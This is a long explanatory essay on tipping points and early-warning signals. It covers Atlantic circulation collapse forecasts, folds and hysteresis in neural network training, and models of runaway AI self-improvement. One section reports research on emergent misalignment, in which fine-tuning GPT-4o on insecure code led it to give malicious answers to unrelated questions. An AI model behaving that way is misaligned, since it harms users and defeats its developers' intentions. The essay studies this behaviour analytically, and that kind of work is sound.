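Both formulas assume that the statistical properties of the random pushes don't change. If the pushes grow stronger, the variance rises even though the recovery rate has not changed. Stronger pushes don't affect the autocorrelation, but longer-lasting ones raise it. For example, in a system far from its fold, only 14 per cent of any gap from equilibrium might remain at the next measurement. If successive pushes have a correlation of 0.8, as they might during a run of warm years, successive measurements have a correlation of 0.84, slightly higher than in the normal form at r = −0.01, close to its fold.

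Genuine slowing down does not always lead to a jump. It also precedes the epidemic model's transcritical bifurcation, where the change is gradual, and it can occur without any bifurcation. The third section's lake with recycling strength c = 0.9 cannot tip, but where its response is steepest, its recovery rate is a twenty-fourth of what it would be without recycling, so the variance is 24 times as high. That is a stronger signal than the tenfold rise in the table.

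Studying only systems that collapsed can also create false evidence of slowing down. Suppose that 1,000 identical systems sit at r = −0.25 with D = 0.03. Over 100 time units, chance alone tips about 60 of them. A run of random pushes in one direction tips each of the 60, so its last measurements drift towards the basin boundary and resemble each other closely. A researcher who saw only these 60 records might conclude that slowing down had preceded the collapses, although the recovery rate was 1 throughout. A fair test must also include the systems that did not collapse.

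### Thresholds without a warning

Tipping caused by noise gives no useful warning. Nothing distinguishes the same 60 systems from the other 940 until the run that tips them begins. Tipping caused by a fast-moving parameter can be just as sudden. In the moving-equilibrium model of the fourth section, a system that has been at rest shows a constant recovery rate of 2 until its equilibrium starts to move too fast for the system to follow.

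A parameter that drifts quickly can hide the signal even at a true fold. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated the normal form 10,000 times with r rising from −1 to 1 in 15 time units. Variance and autocorrelation rose steeply only long after the fold, and this rise was visible across the whole set of simulations but much weaker in single ones. An analyst with only one record must first subtract the trend in the state, which removes part of the slow fluctuation that carries the signal.

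*Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) studied simulated collapses of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) to which all three kinds of tipping could contribute. It compared 50,000 simulations in which the AMOC collapsed with others in which it did not. Two hundred years before the collapse, the standard indicators did not distinguish the two groups.

Researchers also have to measure the right quantity, because recovery slows in only one combination of the system's variables. Lohmann notes that in several climate models, the strength of the Atlantic current shows no warning before the current collapses. Researchers need a detailed model of the system to know which quantity to watch and whether the change that follows will be large or minor. Lohmann calls this a catch-22, since the appeal of general warning signs was that they would work without such a model.

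### A date for the Atlantic

The most disputed use of these methods is Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's attempt to predict when the Atlantic circulation will collapse. Instruments have monitored the circulation continuously only since 2004, so the pair used a substitute, the monthly surface temperature of the ocean south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020, minus twice the average warming of the world's oceans. The variance and autocorrelation of this adjusted record, calculated over 50-year windows, have both been above their early range since about 1970.

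To get a date from this, they assumed that the circulation follows the normal form and that its control parameter stayed constant until 1924 and has since moved towards the fold at a constant rate. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate is proportional to the remaining distance, so an analyst can plot the square against time and extend the line to zero. If the estimated recovery rate falls from 2 to 1.41 in 50 years, its square halves, and the line reaches zero after another 50 years. If the final estimate is 12 per cent too low and the true rate is 1.6, the line reaches zero after another 89 years, nearly four decades later.

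Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used this kind of extrapolation and a second method that fits the whole model to the data at once. Their preprint estimated that the AMOC would collapse in 2057, with a 95 per cent interval of 2034 to 2128. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) reports the published interval as 2025 to 2095. In *Author Correction*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025) disclosed a coding error that had shifted the second method's estimate by eight years. The corrected year is 2065, with an interval of 2037 to 2109.

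These intervals cover only the uncertainty that remains if the model is right. The correction for global warming alone makes a larger difference.

| Global ocean warming subtracted | Estimated year of collapse | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Twice | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

Earlier researchers had subtracted the global mean sea surface temperature once, but Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted it twice because that best matched a more direct estimate of the Atlantic overturning circulation for 1957 to 2004.

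Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the approach on 10,000 artificial records from a system that cannot tip. The system had one equilibrium, a falling trend and random pushes that gradually became longer-lasting. The model-fitting method predicted a collapse date for every record, and extrapolating the autocorrelation did so for about three quarters of them. A third method, which accounts for changes in the pushes, still predicted a date for about half, because when stability is not actually changing, its estimated trend points toward collapse about half the time.

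When the artificial system had a fold and every other assumption held, the Ditlevsens' method was the most accurate of the three. It predicted the collapse too early if the pushes began to last longer, and too late if measurement errors shrank over time. Both changes are plausible for ocean temperatures, which far fewer ships and instruments recorded in 1870 than today. Ben-Yami and colleagues also doubt that the control parameter will keep changing at a constant rate, since carbon dioxide would do so only in an extreme scenario of fossil fuel use.

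The fitted recovery time also gives reason to doubt that the temperature record measures the circulation's stability. The fit implies that before 1924, disturbances died out with a recovery time of about four months. That seems natural for surface water exchanging heat with the air, but the deep ocean takes centuries to adjust.

Other forecasts give similar dates. Panahi, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, put a possible collapse between 2040 and 2065. *Probability Estimates* uses the salt content of the South Atlantic to put it between 2037 and 2064. Nobody has been able to check any of these methods against a real collapse of the circulation, so their agreement is limited evidence that the dates are right.

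Physical models don't settle the matter either. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) found that the circulation weakened but did not collapse completely in any of 34 climate models, even under extreme warming or freshwater input. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) found that the circulation in its model collapsed at 2 °C of warming when carbon dioxide rose quickly, but remained stable up to 5.5 °C when carbon dioxide rose by only 0.5 parts per million a year. If the real ocean behaves this way, it has no fixed threshold whose date could be estimated from the temperature record. A collapse remains possible, but the critique removes the grounds for trusting a prediction that it will happen in a particular decade.

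### Detectors trained on simulations

Researchers can train a neural network on simulated records to recognize the patterns that precede each kind of bifurcation, rather than choosing an indicator in advance. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo (2025), in *Deep Learning and Dynamical Systems Approaches to Critical Transitions*, trained one to sort records into four classes: fold, transcritical, the onset of oscillations, and no bifurcation. It outperformed the traditional indicators. When the random pushes lasted longer, it remained accurate on four of six well-known models from ecology, epidemiology and other fields, but its accuracy declined on the other two, both of which have a fold.

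A second detector was designed to find flickering, in which noise moves a system back and forth between two stable states before it settles in one. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo tested it on six systems outside its training data, with 300 simulations of each. In half the tests, a temporary increase in noise imitated flickering. The detector usually told the two apart, while using variance was hardly better than guessing. In real records, the detector found flickering before two dormice went into hibernation and before the end of a wet period in Africa several thousand years ago, but it missed the flickering in two other dormice.

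Learned detectors can work on systems they were not trained on, and they avoid one kind of false alarm that makes variance unreliable as a warning sign. But they have been tested on only a few known transitions in real data, which gives little evidence of how often they would raise an alarm in a system that does not tip. Lohmann points out that climate observations cover only a small part of the climate's possible behavior.

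### What data a test needs

Warning methods need long, detailed and unbroken records, which *Tipping points and cascading transitions* describes as scarce even in climate research. The measurements should also be evenly spaced and made in the same way. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The parameter must change slowly compared with the system's recovery from disturbances, and the nature of those disturbances must not change. It is better still if researchers can repeat a disturbance, because they can then measure the recovery rate directly.

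No published series on AI use or capability seems to meet these requirements. Chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, so a survey repeated every two weeks since then would have produced only about a hundred values. If people's habits take a month to recover from a disturbance, detecting a doubling of the variance would take about ten years of data, plus another ten for the baseline. Daily logs could shorten this if habits recover within days, but use has grown quickly from the start, so there is no steady period to serve as a baseline.

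Capability scores fit the method even less well. Companies release new models at irregular intervals, and each score belongs to a different model, so changes in the scores do not show one system recovering from disturbances. The variance of scores also shrinks near the maximum, simply because they have less room to vary, and developers then move to harder tests. The method is more promising for the training of a single network, because researchers can record the network's state at every step, repeat the run and disturb it on purpose.

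## Do neural networks show such jumps when they are trained?

Training is the easiest place to look for folds in AI, because researchers can repeat a run and move a setting up and then back down.

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on a set of examples. The weights are therefore the state variables. Large networks have billions of them, so researchers often track a single measure of behaviour instead, such as the share of harmful answers. The control parameters are the settings researchers choose, such as the learning rate (the size of each step), the mix of data, and the strength of any regularisation (a penalty added to the loss).

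A sudden change during a run with fixed settings is not a bifurcation. Suppose a skill x follows dx/dt = x(1 − x) and starts at 0.0001. It stays below 0.01 for 4.6 time units, then climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 between t = 7.0 and t = 11.4. A graph of x seems to show a jump, but no equilibrium has vanished. The skill grows slowly at first because it starts close to the unstable equilibrium at zero.

### Memories that appear and vanish

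Training time can play the part of a control parameter in a recurrent network, whose neurons feed back into one another. Such a network has dynamics of its own even when its weights are fixed. Its activity is then the state, and training slowly moves the weights. The simplest example is one neuron that excites itself:

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + b

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The neuron has two stable states when b is between −0.53 and 0.53, with a fold at each end of that range.

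In 1993, Kenji Doya pointed out that such bifurcations cause trouble in training. Many training methods calculate how much the network's activity would change if a weight changed slightly. In the example, a small change in b moves a stable equilibrium by that change divided by the recovery rate. The recovery rate is zero at a fold, so the calculated effect grows without limit near the fold, and a single training step can change the weights by far too much. According to a 1988 proposal, however, networks need bifurcations, because a network with only one stable state cannot store several memories.

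In *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) found that bifurcations both create and destroy memories. A Hopfield network stores each memory as a stable equilibrium and recalls it when an input falls in that equilibrium's basin. Their network had 81 neurons and 3,240 weights, and it learned from six random patterns shown in rotation. They took the weights from many moments in training, held each set fixed, and located the network's equilibria for each set.

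At first the only stable state was zero activity. It became unstable in a pitchfork bifurcation at t = 6.5, which left two stable states, and folds created more from t = 22.9 onwards. At about t = 509, two stable equilibria each met an unstable one and vanished. The network had a separate memory of the fifth pattern at t = 500 but had lost it by t = 2,000. Folds also erased old memories when the network began learning a new set of patterns, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

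These are true folds, but they occur in the network's activity, with the weights as parameters. They do not show that training itself has two stable states. Most language models also do not settle into an equilibrium to produce each word, so the result does not apply directly to them.

*Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) reports a hysteresis loop in a network that had learned two groups of patterns. The researchers found it by applying an external field that favoured one group over the other. The loop is evidence that the network had learned two stable states, but the field was not a training setting.

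### A fold in the penalty on large weights

The best evidence for a fold in training itself involves a common penalty on large weights, called L2 regularisation or weight decay. Let β be its strength. The simplest case is a chain of layers with one weight each, all equal to w, that should learn to multiply its input by 0.8. With two layers, the chain multiplies by w². Apart from a constant factor, training follows

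dw/dt = w(0.8 − β − w²)

This is the pitchfork from the first section. As β rises to 0.8, the multiplier w² shrinks gradually to zero, and it grows back through the same values as β falls. With three layers, the multiplier is w³ and the equation becomes

dw/dt = w(0.8w − w⁴ − β)

Now w = 0 is stable for every positive β. A second stable equilibrium, where the chain has learned something, exists only while β is below 0.351. The multiplier at this second equilibrium is 0.39 when β = 0.3 and 0.2 at the fold, where β = 0.351. Beyond the fold the multiplier drops to zero, and lowering β again does not restore it, because w = 0 stays stable. Lowering β does reduce the disturbance needed to restart learning, since the basin boundary falls from w = 0.41 at β = 0.3 to 0.13 at β = 0.1.

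*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) extends this theory to networks that have many inputs and outputs and whose output is proportional to the input. Such a network learns or loses one feature of the data at a time. Each transition is gradual if the network has two layers of weights and abrupt if it has more.

Physicists call the abrupt kind a first-order phase transition. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) defines such transitions by the lowest loss that any choice of weights could achieve, so they need not coincide with folds. In the three-layer chain, the learned state and w = 0 have equal loss at β = 0.295, but the learned state vanishes only at β = 0.351. Between these values, a trained chain stays in the learned state even though w = 0 has a lower loss.

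In *Geometry of Learning*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) raised β in small steps, starting each run from the previous run's final weights. The error changed smoothly in networks with two layers of weights and jumped in those with three. A network that classified handwritten digits had five transitions. The threshold shifted when the researchers started from fresh weights instead, as we would expect if two stable states coexist.

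Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, later tested what happens when β comes back down. They used a three-layer network with 170 weights and data with two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. The formula for the chain gives folds at β = 0.41 and 0.35, and they measured them at 0.42 and 0.36. They trained networks just above one or both of these thresholds, then lowered β and continued training.

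| Starting point | Time to learn both features at the lower β |
|---|---|
| Fresh weights | About 10 passes through the data |
| Weaker feature lost | About 5,500 passes |
| Both features lost | More than 10,000 passes |

Networks with the same settings therefore behaved differently for thousands of passes, depending on their histories. They eventually recovered because each training step uses a random batch of examples, which adds noise. When the researchers varied the learning rate over a tenfold range, the average wait before recovery changed as Kramers's formula predicts for noise-driven escape.

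The numbers are less certain than the pattern. The barrier inferred from the waits is about 50 times the lowest barrier Ersoy and Wiesner calculated, and they attribute the gap to the network's many dimensions. They also give the lower β as 0.32 in the text but 0.03 in a figure caption. The value 0.03 fits the theory better, because according to the chain's equation, learning the weaker feature lowers the loss only if β is below 0.295.

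### Does a fold explain delayed generalisation?

Some networks fit their training examples almost perfectly but keep failing on new ones, then suddenly succeed on new ones after much more training. Researchers call this grokking. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel proposed in 2024 that it resembles a first-order transition, with a barrier that delays the change. Ersoy and Wiesner report that Zhang and colleagues later found no such barrier and instead compared grokking to the slow relaxation of glass.

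Ersoy and Wiesner propose that noise eventually frees the network from a poorer stable state. To imitate grokking, they took a network that had lost the weaker feature and trained it on only 25 examples. Its error on new data stayed high for about 1,500 passes and then fell sharply. But they deliberately started the network in the poorer state, whereas grokking normally happens in networks that start from fresh weights. Their result shows that being stuck in a poorer state can cause such a delay, but not that this is the usual cause.

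*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports how grokking depends on weight decay in an arithmetic task, with ten runs at each value. No run generalised at 0.001 or 0.01, all did at the four values from 0.1 to 1, three did at 2, and none did at 5. There appears to be an upper threshold, but the apparent lower one may only reflect when the runs ended. Generalisation took about 2,100 steps at 1 and 12,700 at 0.1. If the delay keeps growing in inverse proportion to weight decay, as the paper's theory predicts, it would exceed 100,000 steps at 0.01. The sweep also cannot reveal hysteresis, because it did not change the weight decay of networks that had already generalised.

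### A setting that left no trace

Other networks adjust to a changed penalty without any sign of their history. In *Unsupervised Neural-Implicit Laser Absorption Tomography for Quantitative Imaging of Unsteady Flames*, Molnar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reconstruct a flame's temperature and water vapour from 32 laser beams. A regularisation weight set how strongly training favoured smooth reconstructions.

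They trained some networks with this weight fixed at 10⁻⁸. They started others at 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁶ and switched them to 10⁻⁸ halfway through. Each condition had ten networks. After the switch, the networks quickly joined the path of those trained at 10⁻⁸ throughout, whether they had started at the lower or the higher weight.

This is good evidence against two stable states at 10⁻⁸, at least any that training could reach from those starting points. It doesn't contradict the results on weight decay, because weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, where a deep network learns extremely slowly, and a penalty on rough reconstructions doesn't have this effect. Whether training has a fold therefore depends on the network and setting, and has to be tested in each case.

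### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, varied the share of bad examples in training sets of 6,000 to see how sharply misalignment sets in. Misaligned answers appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice was incorrect, but for code the share of bad examples had to reach 75 per cent. Yet a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters had already strengthened at 5 per cent, when the misalignment score was still zero. This suggests that part of the apparent threshold comes from the scoring, because a score that counts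 only clearly malicious answers will not register a gradual change inside the model until the change is large enough to produce them.

Researchers have also looked for a sudden onset of misalignment during fine-tuning. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues found that a model learned misalignment within a narrow window of steps, and that Arnold and Lörch found that its behaviour changed well after the gradients peaked in size. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues could not reproduce a consistent internal transition that coincided with misaligned behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models showed consistent emergent misalignment, and that stopping the fine-tuning early usually prevented it. Learning misalignment within a narrow window of steps is a change over time at fixed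 settings, which does not require a fold.

Misalignment fell quickly when Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and retrained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice instead reduced the share to 0.5 per cent in as many steps, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

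Retraining on only good examples easily reverses the misalignment, but this does not show whether a model's history matters when the data are mixed. Suppose a model became misaligned when the share of bad examples rose above 60 per cent and recovered only when that share fell below 20 per cent. Retraining on only good examples would still work. The bacteria that Ozbudak and colleagues studied showed hysteresis, yet they also switched off once TMG was low enough.

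A direct test would be to fine-tune an aligned and a misaligned model on the same mix of good and bad examples, repeat this with several shares of bad examples, and see whether the two models end up alike each time. Wang and colleagues varied the share only for models that started out aligned, and they retrained the misaligned model only on good data.

Rao and colleagues came closer to testing whether training history matters by fine-tuning a model on bad, then good, then bad financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted the second round of bad advice. This looked like hysteresis, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. This removes the apparent evidence for hysteresis, but they studied only one base model, so the result doesn't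 rule it out elsewhere.

### An instability that shows late

A network may also cross a stability limit without any visible change at first. In the simplest form of training, each step multiplies a small deviation from the best weights by 1 − a, where a is the learning rate times the curvature of the loss. The deviation shrinks if a is between 0 and 2. If a is above 2, the deviation changes sign at every step and grows. The change at a = 2 is a period-doubling bifurcation, in which the equilibrium becomes unstable but still exists, whereas at a fold it would vanish.

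Suppose that a is 1.5 for ten steps, which shrinks the deviation about a thousandfold, and then rises to 2.1. The deviation now grows by 10 per cent a step, but it takes 73 steps to return to its original size, and until then training looks more stable than it did at the start.

Itin (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, measured this delay in a network that classified images of clothing. He raised the learning rate so that *a* increased steadily through its limit, and tracked a tiny deviation introduced at the start. At one ramp speed, when *a* started at 10 per cent of the limit, the deviation regained its original size only when *a* reached 111.5 per cent. When *a* started at 90 per cent, this happened at 102 per cent. A slower ramp would remove the delay at a fold, but it does not here, because it also gives the deviation longer to shrink before *a* reaches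 the limit.

Noise shortens the delay by keeping the deviation from becoming too small. With moderate noise, the deviation rose sharply at 105 to 106 per cent of the limit for every starting point up to half the limit. With stronger noise, it rose sharply as soon as *a* crossed the limit.

A training run that still looks stable may therefore already be past its limit. The delay could also be mistaken for hysteresis when a researcher sweeps the learning rate up and down, because the upward sweep would overshoot the limit even in a network with only one stable state below it. The researcher could locate the limit by holding the learning rate fixed at several values and adding a small disturbance at each.

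## Could AI capability as a whole jump because a stable state vanished?

Each new AI model now helps researchers build the next one, so AI development contains a feedback loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff at one developer wrote their own code at first, then took short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025–2026 used agents that could write entire files.

The idea that such a loop could run away is much older. In a 1965 passage quoted in *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026), I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that feedback loops often cause thresholds. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement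 to their book on superintelligence, they compare AI to nuclear fission. When a little more uranium raises the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above one, a reaction that would have died out runs away.

Fission has a threshold, but it isn't a fold. Suppose an outside source adds 100 neutrons in each generation and each neutron produces m new ones. The number of neutrons settles at 100/(1 − m), which is 200 at m = 0.5, 1,000 at m = 0.9 and 10,000 at m = 0.99. At m = 1 it can't settle. The stable state vanishes because it rises without limit as m approaches 1, not because it meets an unstable state, as it would in a fold. If the operators bring m back to 0.9, the number returns to 1,000, so there is no hysteresis either.

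Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a human brain is much like a chimpanzee's, only three or four times larger, yet only humans have reached the moon, which suggests that a modest change in size can have enormous effects. A system with a single stable state could also produce such effects if it responded steeply, without any stable state vanishing. They accept that nobody knows how far AI is from such a threshold, and that the thresholds that applied to humans may not apply to AI systems, which had some knowledge of language and science from the start.

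### What would the stable state be?

AI capability can have a fold only if it has a stable state that can vanish, which means something must pull capability back toward that state after a disturbance. Years of growth don't rule this out, because a growing quantity can still follow a stable state that moves.

Outside inputs, such as computing power and money, may determine the level of AI capability. If so, capability would rise as the inputs grew, stop rising if they stopped growing, and fall if they fell.

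Alternatively, the stable state could be a steady pace of improvement. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this might work: each discovery makes the next harder to find, but companies hire more researchers and buy more computing power, which keeps progress at roughly the same speed. A lucky run of discoveries would speed up progress only briefly, because it would use up the easier ideas sooner.

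### A model with one fold or two

*A Unified Framework* adopts the first possibility. Its equation is

dX/dt = F − aX(1 − pX)(1 − qX)

X is an idealized measure of AI capability, and F stands for outside drivers such as computing power, data and investment. The constant a sets how strongly X is held back, p sets the level at which growth becomes self-reinforcing, and q sets a ceiling.

With a = p = 1 and q = 0, there is no ceiling and the equation becomes

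dX/dt = F − X + X²

When F = 0, X has a stable equilibrium at 0 and an unstable one at 1. At F = 0.16 they have moved to 0.2 and 0.8, and at F = 0.25 they meet at 0.5 and vanish. Beyond this fold, X grows to infinity in finite time, as in the normal form.

With q = 0.1, the fold moves only slightly, to F = 0.238, but X no longer grows forever. It leaves the lower state at about 0.49 and settles at about 10. X returns to the lower state only if F falls below the return fold at −12.6, so the change is permanent if F can't be negative.

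With q = 0.01, the fold is at 0.249 and X settles at about 100, so here too the size of the jump is hard to predict from the approach to the fold.

The permanence follows from the choice of formula. For any q between 0 and p, the upper state X = 1/q is still a stable equilibrium at F = 0, so removing the outside drivers never brings X down. The preprint assumes the terms of its equation rather than deriving them from AI research or fitting them to data, and it presents the model as an analogy.

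The most questionable term is −aX, which the preprint describes as the difficulties that impede progress. This term removes existing capability, so if F dropped to zero while X was 0.4, X would decline towards zero. Difficulties normally slow the next improvement but leave existing models as capable as before. The fold depends on this term, because without it the equation becomes dX/dt = F + X², which has no equilibrium for any positive F.

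### A threshold without a fold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, lets difficulty slow progress without undoing it. His capability measure, x, rises as the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks falls. Its rate of growth is a product of three factors:

dx/dt = r × f(x) × e^Φ

Here r is the baseline productivity of research, f(x) shrinks as discoveries become harder, and e^Φ is the boost from AI, which grows with x after a delay.

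Whether the loop amplifies itself depends on how the last two factors change. Let σ be the fraction by which rising difficulty cuts productivity for each small unit of progress. Let a be the fraction by which AI's help could raise productivity, and χ the share of that gain which survives testing, integration and deployment. Burtsev calls the ratio

R = χa/σ

a reproduction number, by analogy with epidemics. If R is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to further improvements that outweigh the added difficulty. If R is below 1, its effect fades.

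Nothing in this equation pulls x down, so crossing R = 1 does not remove an equilibrium of x. The threshold concerns the pace. To see how, ignore the delay and suppose that baseline productivity grows at a steady rate n, as companies hire people and buy computers. The pace of progress, v, then follows

dv/dt = v(n − σ(1 − R)v)

If n, σ and R stay constant and R is below 1, the pace settles at n/(σ(1 − R)). This is twice the pace without feedback when R = 0.5, and ten times when R = 0.9. As R approaches 1, the steady pace rises without limit, as the level of neutrons does, and at R = 1 there is no steady pace. An observer would see progress speed up as R approached 1, rather than jump after a period of calm. Disturbances in the pace die out at the rate n for every R below 1, so critical slowing down would give no warning.

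In his own scenarios, Burtsev holds r constant, varies the feedback strength a, and includes a half-year delay. He sets today's capability at 0, artificial general intelligence (AGI, broadly human-level ability) at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8, and the limit of current research methods at 1. He chose r so that, without feedback, AGI would arrive after 24 years, roughly in line with expert surveys.

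| Feedback strength a | Highest value of R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

These results follow from chosen values and are not forecasts. Burtsev notes that no direct estimates exist for the feedback strength or for how quickly research becomes harder.

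At a = 3, R starts at 0.75, rises above 1 when x reaches about 0.11, and falls back below 1 when x reaches about 0.30. It falls because discoveries become harder near the limit of current methods. A scientific breakthrough could move that limit outwards and raise R again, so such episodes could recur.

### Why fast progress does not settle the question

The crossing in this scenario would be almost impossible to see, because a graph of capability would look nearly straight. Although R stays above 1 for about five years, the equation gives a pace close to 0.04 units a year from the start until AGI. The feedback is just strong enough to cancel the growing difficulty. Without it, the pace would have roughly halved by x = 0.30.

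Progress can also be fast without any feedback. Doubling r while a = 0 brings AGI in 12 years, slightly sooner than in the a = 3 scenario, even though R stays at zero. More researchers and computers speed up progress without changing R, unless they also change how well AI's contributions feed into the next model. Burtsev therefore calls rapid growth "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that the threshold has been crossed.

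Economic models have the same difficulty. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that when feedback is barely strong enough for explosive growth, the effect on output may take many decades to appear.

Measuring a single laboratory may not be enough either. Suppose each of three laboratories has an R of 0.6 from its own work and gains 0.25 from each of the other two. No laboratory could sustain the amplification alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Burtsev simulates a similar open network of researchers, in which superintelligence arrives 2.8 years after AGI.

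### Where a fold could enter

A fold may be more likely to be found in AI companies' finances than in knowledge. Computer chips wear out and become obsolete, so the total value of a company's equipment falls unless it keeps buying more. This depreciation provides the downward pull that capability itself seems to lack. Investment in equipment depends partly on revenue, which depends on capability, which in turn depends on the equipment.

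Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, include such a loop. In their model, capital can run away only if reinvestment rises more than in proportion to capital, and only from above a critical level. A made-up example with outside funding, s, shows how this could produce a fold:

dK/dt = s − 0.5K + 0.1K²

K is the stock of equipment, which loses value at a rate of 0.5 a year, s is outside funding, and 0.1K² is reinvested revenue. With s = 0.4, the industry has a stable state at K = 1, where most of its investment comes from outside funding. If something lifted K above the second equilibrium, at K = 4, increasing reinvestment would keep it growing. The two equilibria meet at K = 2.5 when s reaches 0.625. Once K has passed 5, it grows even if outside funding stops.

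This is the preprint's equation with a = 0.5, p = 0.2 and q = 0, but each term now has a concrete meaning. A saturated market would add a ceiling, which would create a second stable state.

The fold depends on reinvestment rising with the square of K. If reinvestment rose only in proportion to K, there would be at most one equilibrium and no jump. Some figures seem to suggest accelerating returns. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized eightfold rate in 2026.

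Todd's explanation doesn't depend on increasing returns. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold a year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. To test for the fold, researchers would need to know how much extra revenue an extra unit of equipment brings in, and whether this rises with the total.

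### If knowledge only accumulates

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the "last invention" that people would need to make, which suggests that the change would be irreversible. But a change can be irreversible without a fold. Knowledge accumulates, and if it never decays, gains in it are permanent even without hysteresis. In Burtsev's a = 3 scenario, for example, R falls back below 1 long before AGI, but superintelligence still arrives 71 years sooner than it would have without feedback.

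Knowledge about AI can become permanent as it accumulates, because anyone who holds a trained model's file can copy it, and a published method is very hard to suppress. But using that knowledge takes chips, electricity and people. If these disappeared, the knowledge might survive while the capability that people could use declined.

A pause would therefore have different effects in the two models. In the preprint's model, cutting F before the jump lowers capability, but cutting it to zero afterwards leaves capability near the upper state. In Burtsev's model, r multiplies AI's contribution as well as people's, so setting it to zero stops progress at any stage without reversing it, and R is unchanged when research resumes. Both results follow from where the modellers placed the outside inputs, so neither is evidence about whether AI systems could continue the research after people withdrew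 their support.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities. It studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when models from other companies were included.

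METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

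Cotra roughly estimates that researchers' work would have to speed up ten times to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must do so two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work must speed up four to nine times, the square of the algorithms' speed-up. Cotra raises the estimate to ten because ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

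On these figures, most of the gain in researchers' speed does not translate into faster progress. Code output exaggerates the effect for similar reasons. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that researchers' effective output has more than doubled, if the code is as good as before.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying the percentage responses along it. For instance, if 10 per cent more capability raised research output by 8 per cent, and this raised capability by a further 5 per cent, the product would be 0.5 (0.8 × 0.625). They roughly calculated in September 2026 that the feedback was below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration but was getting stronger.

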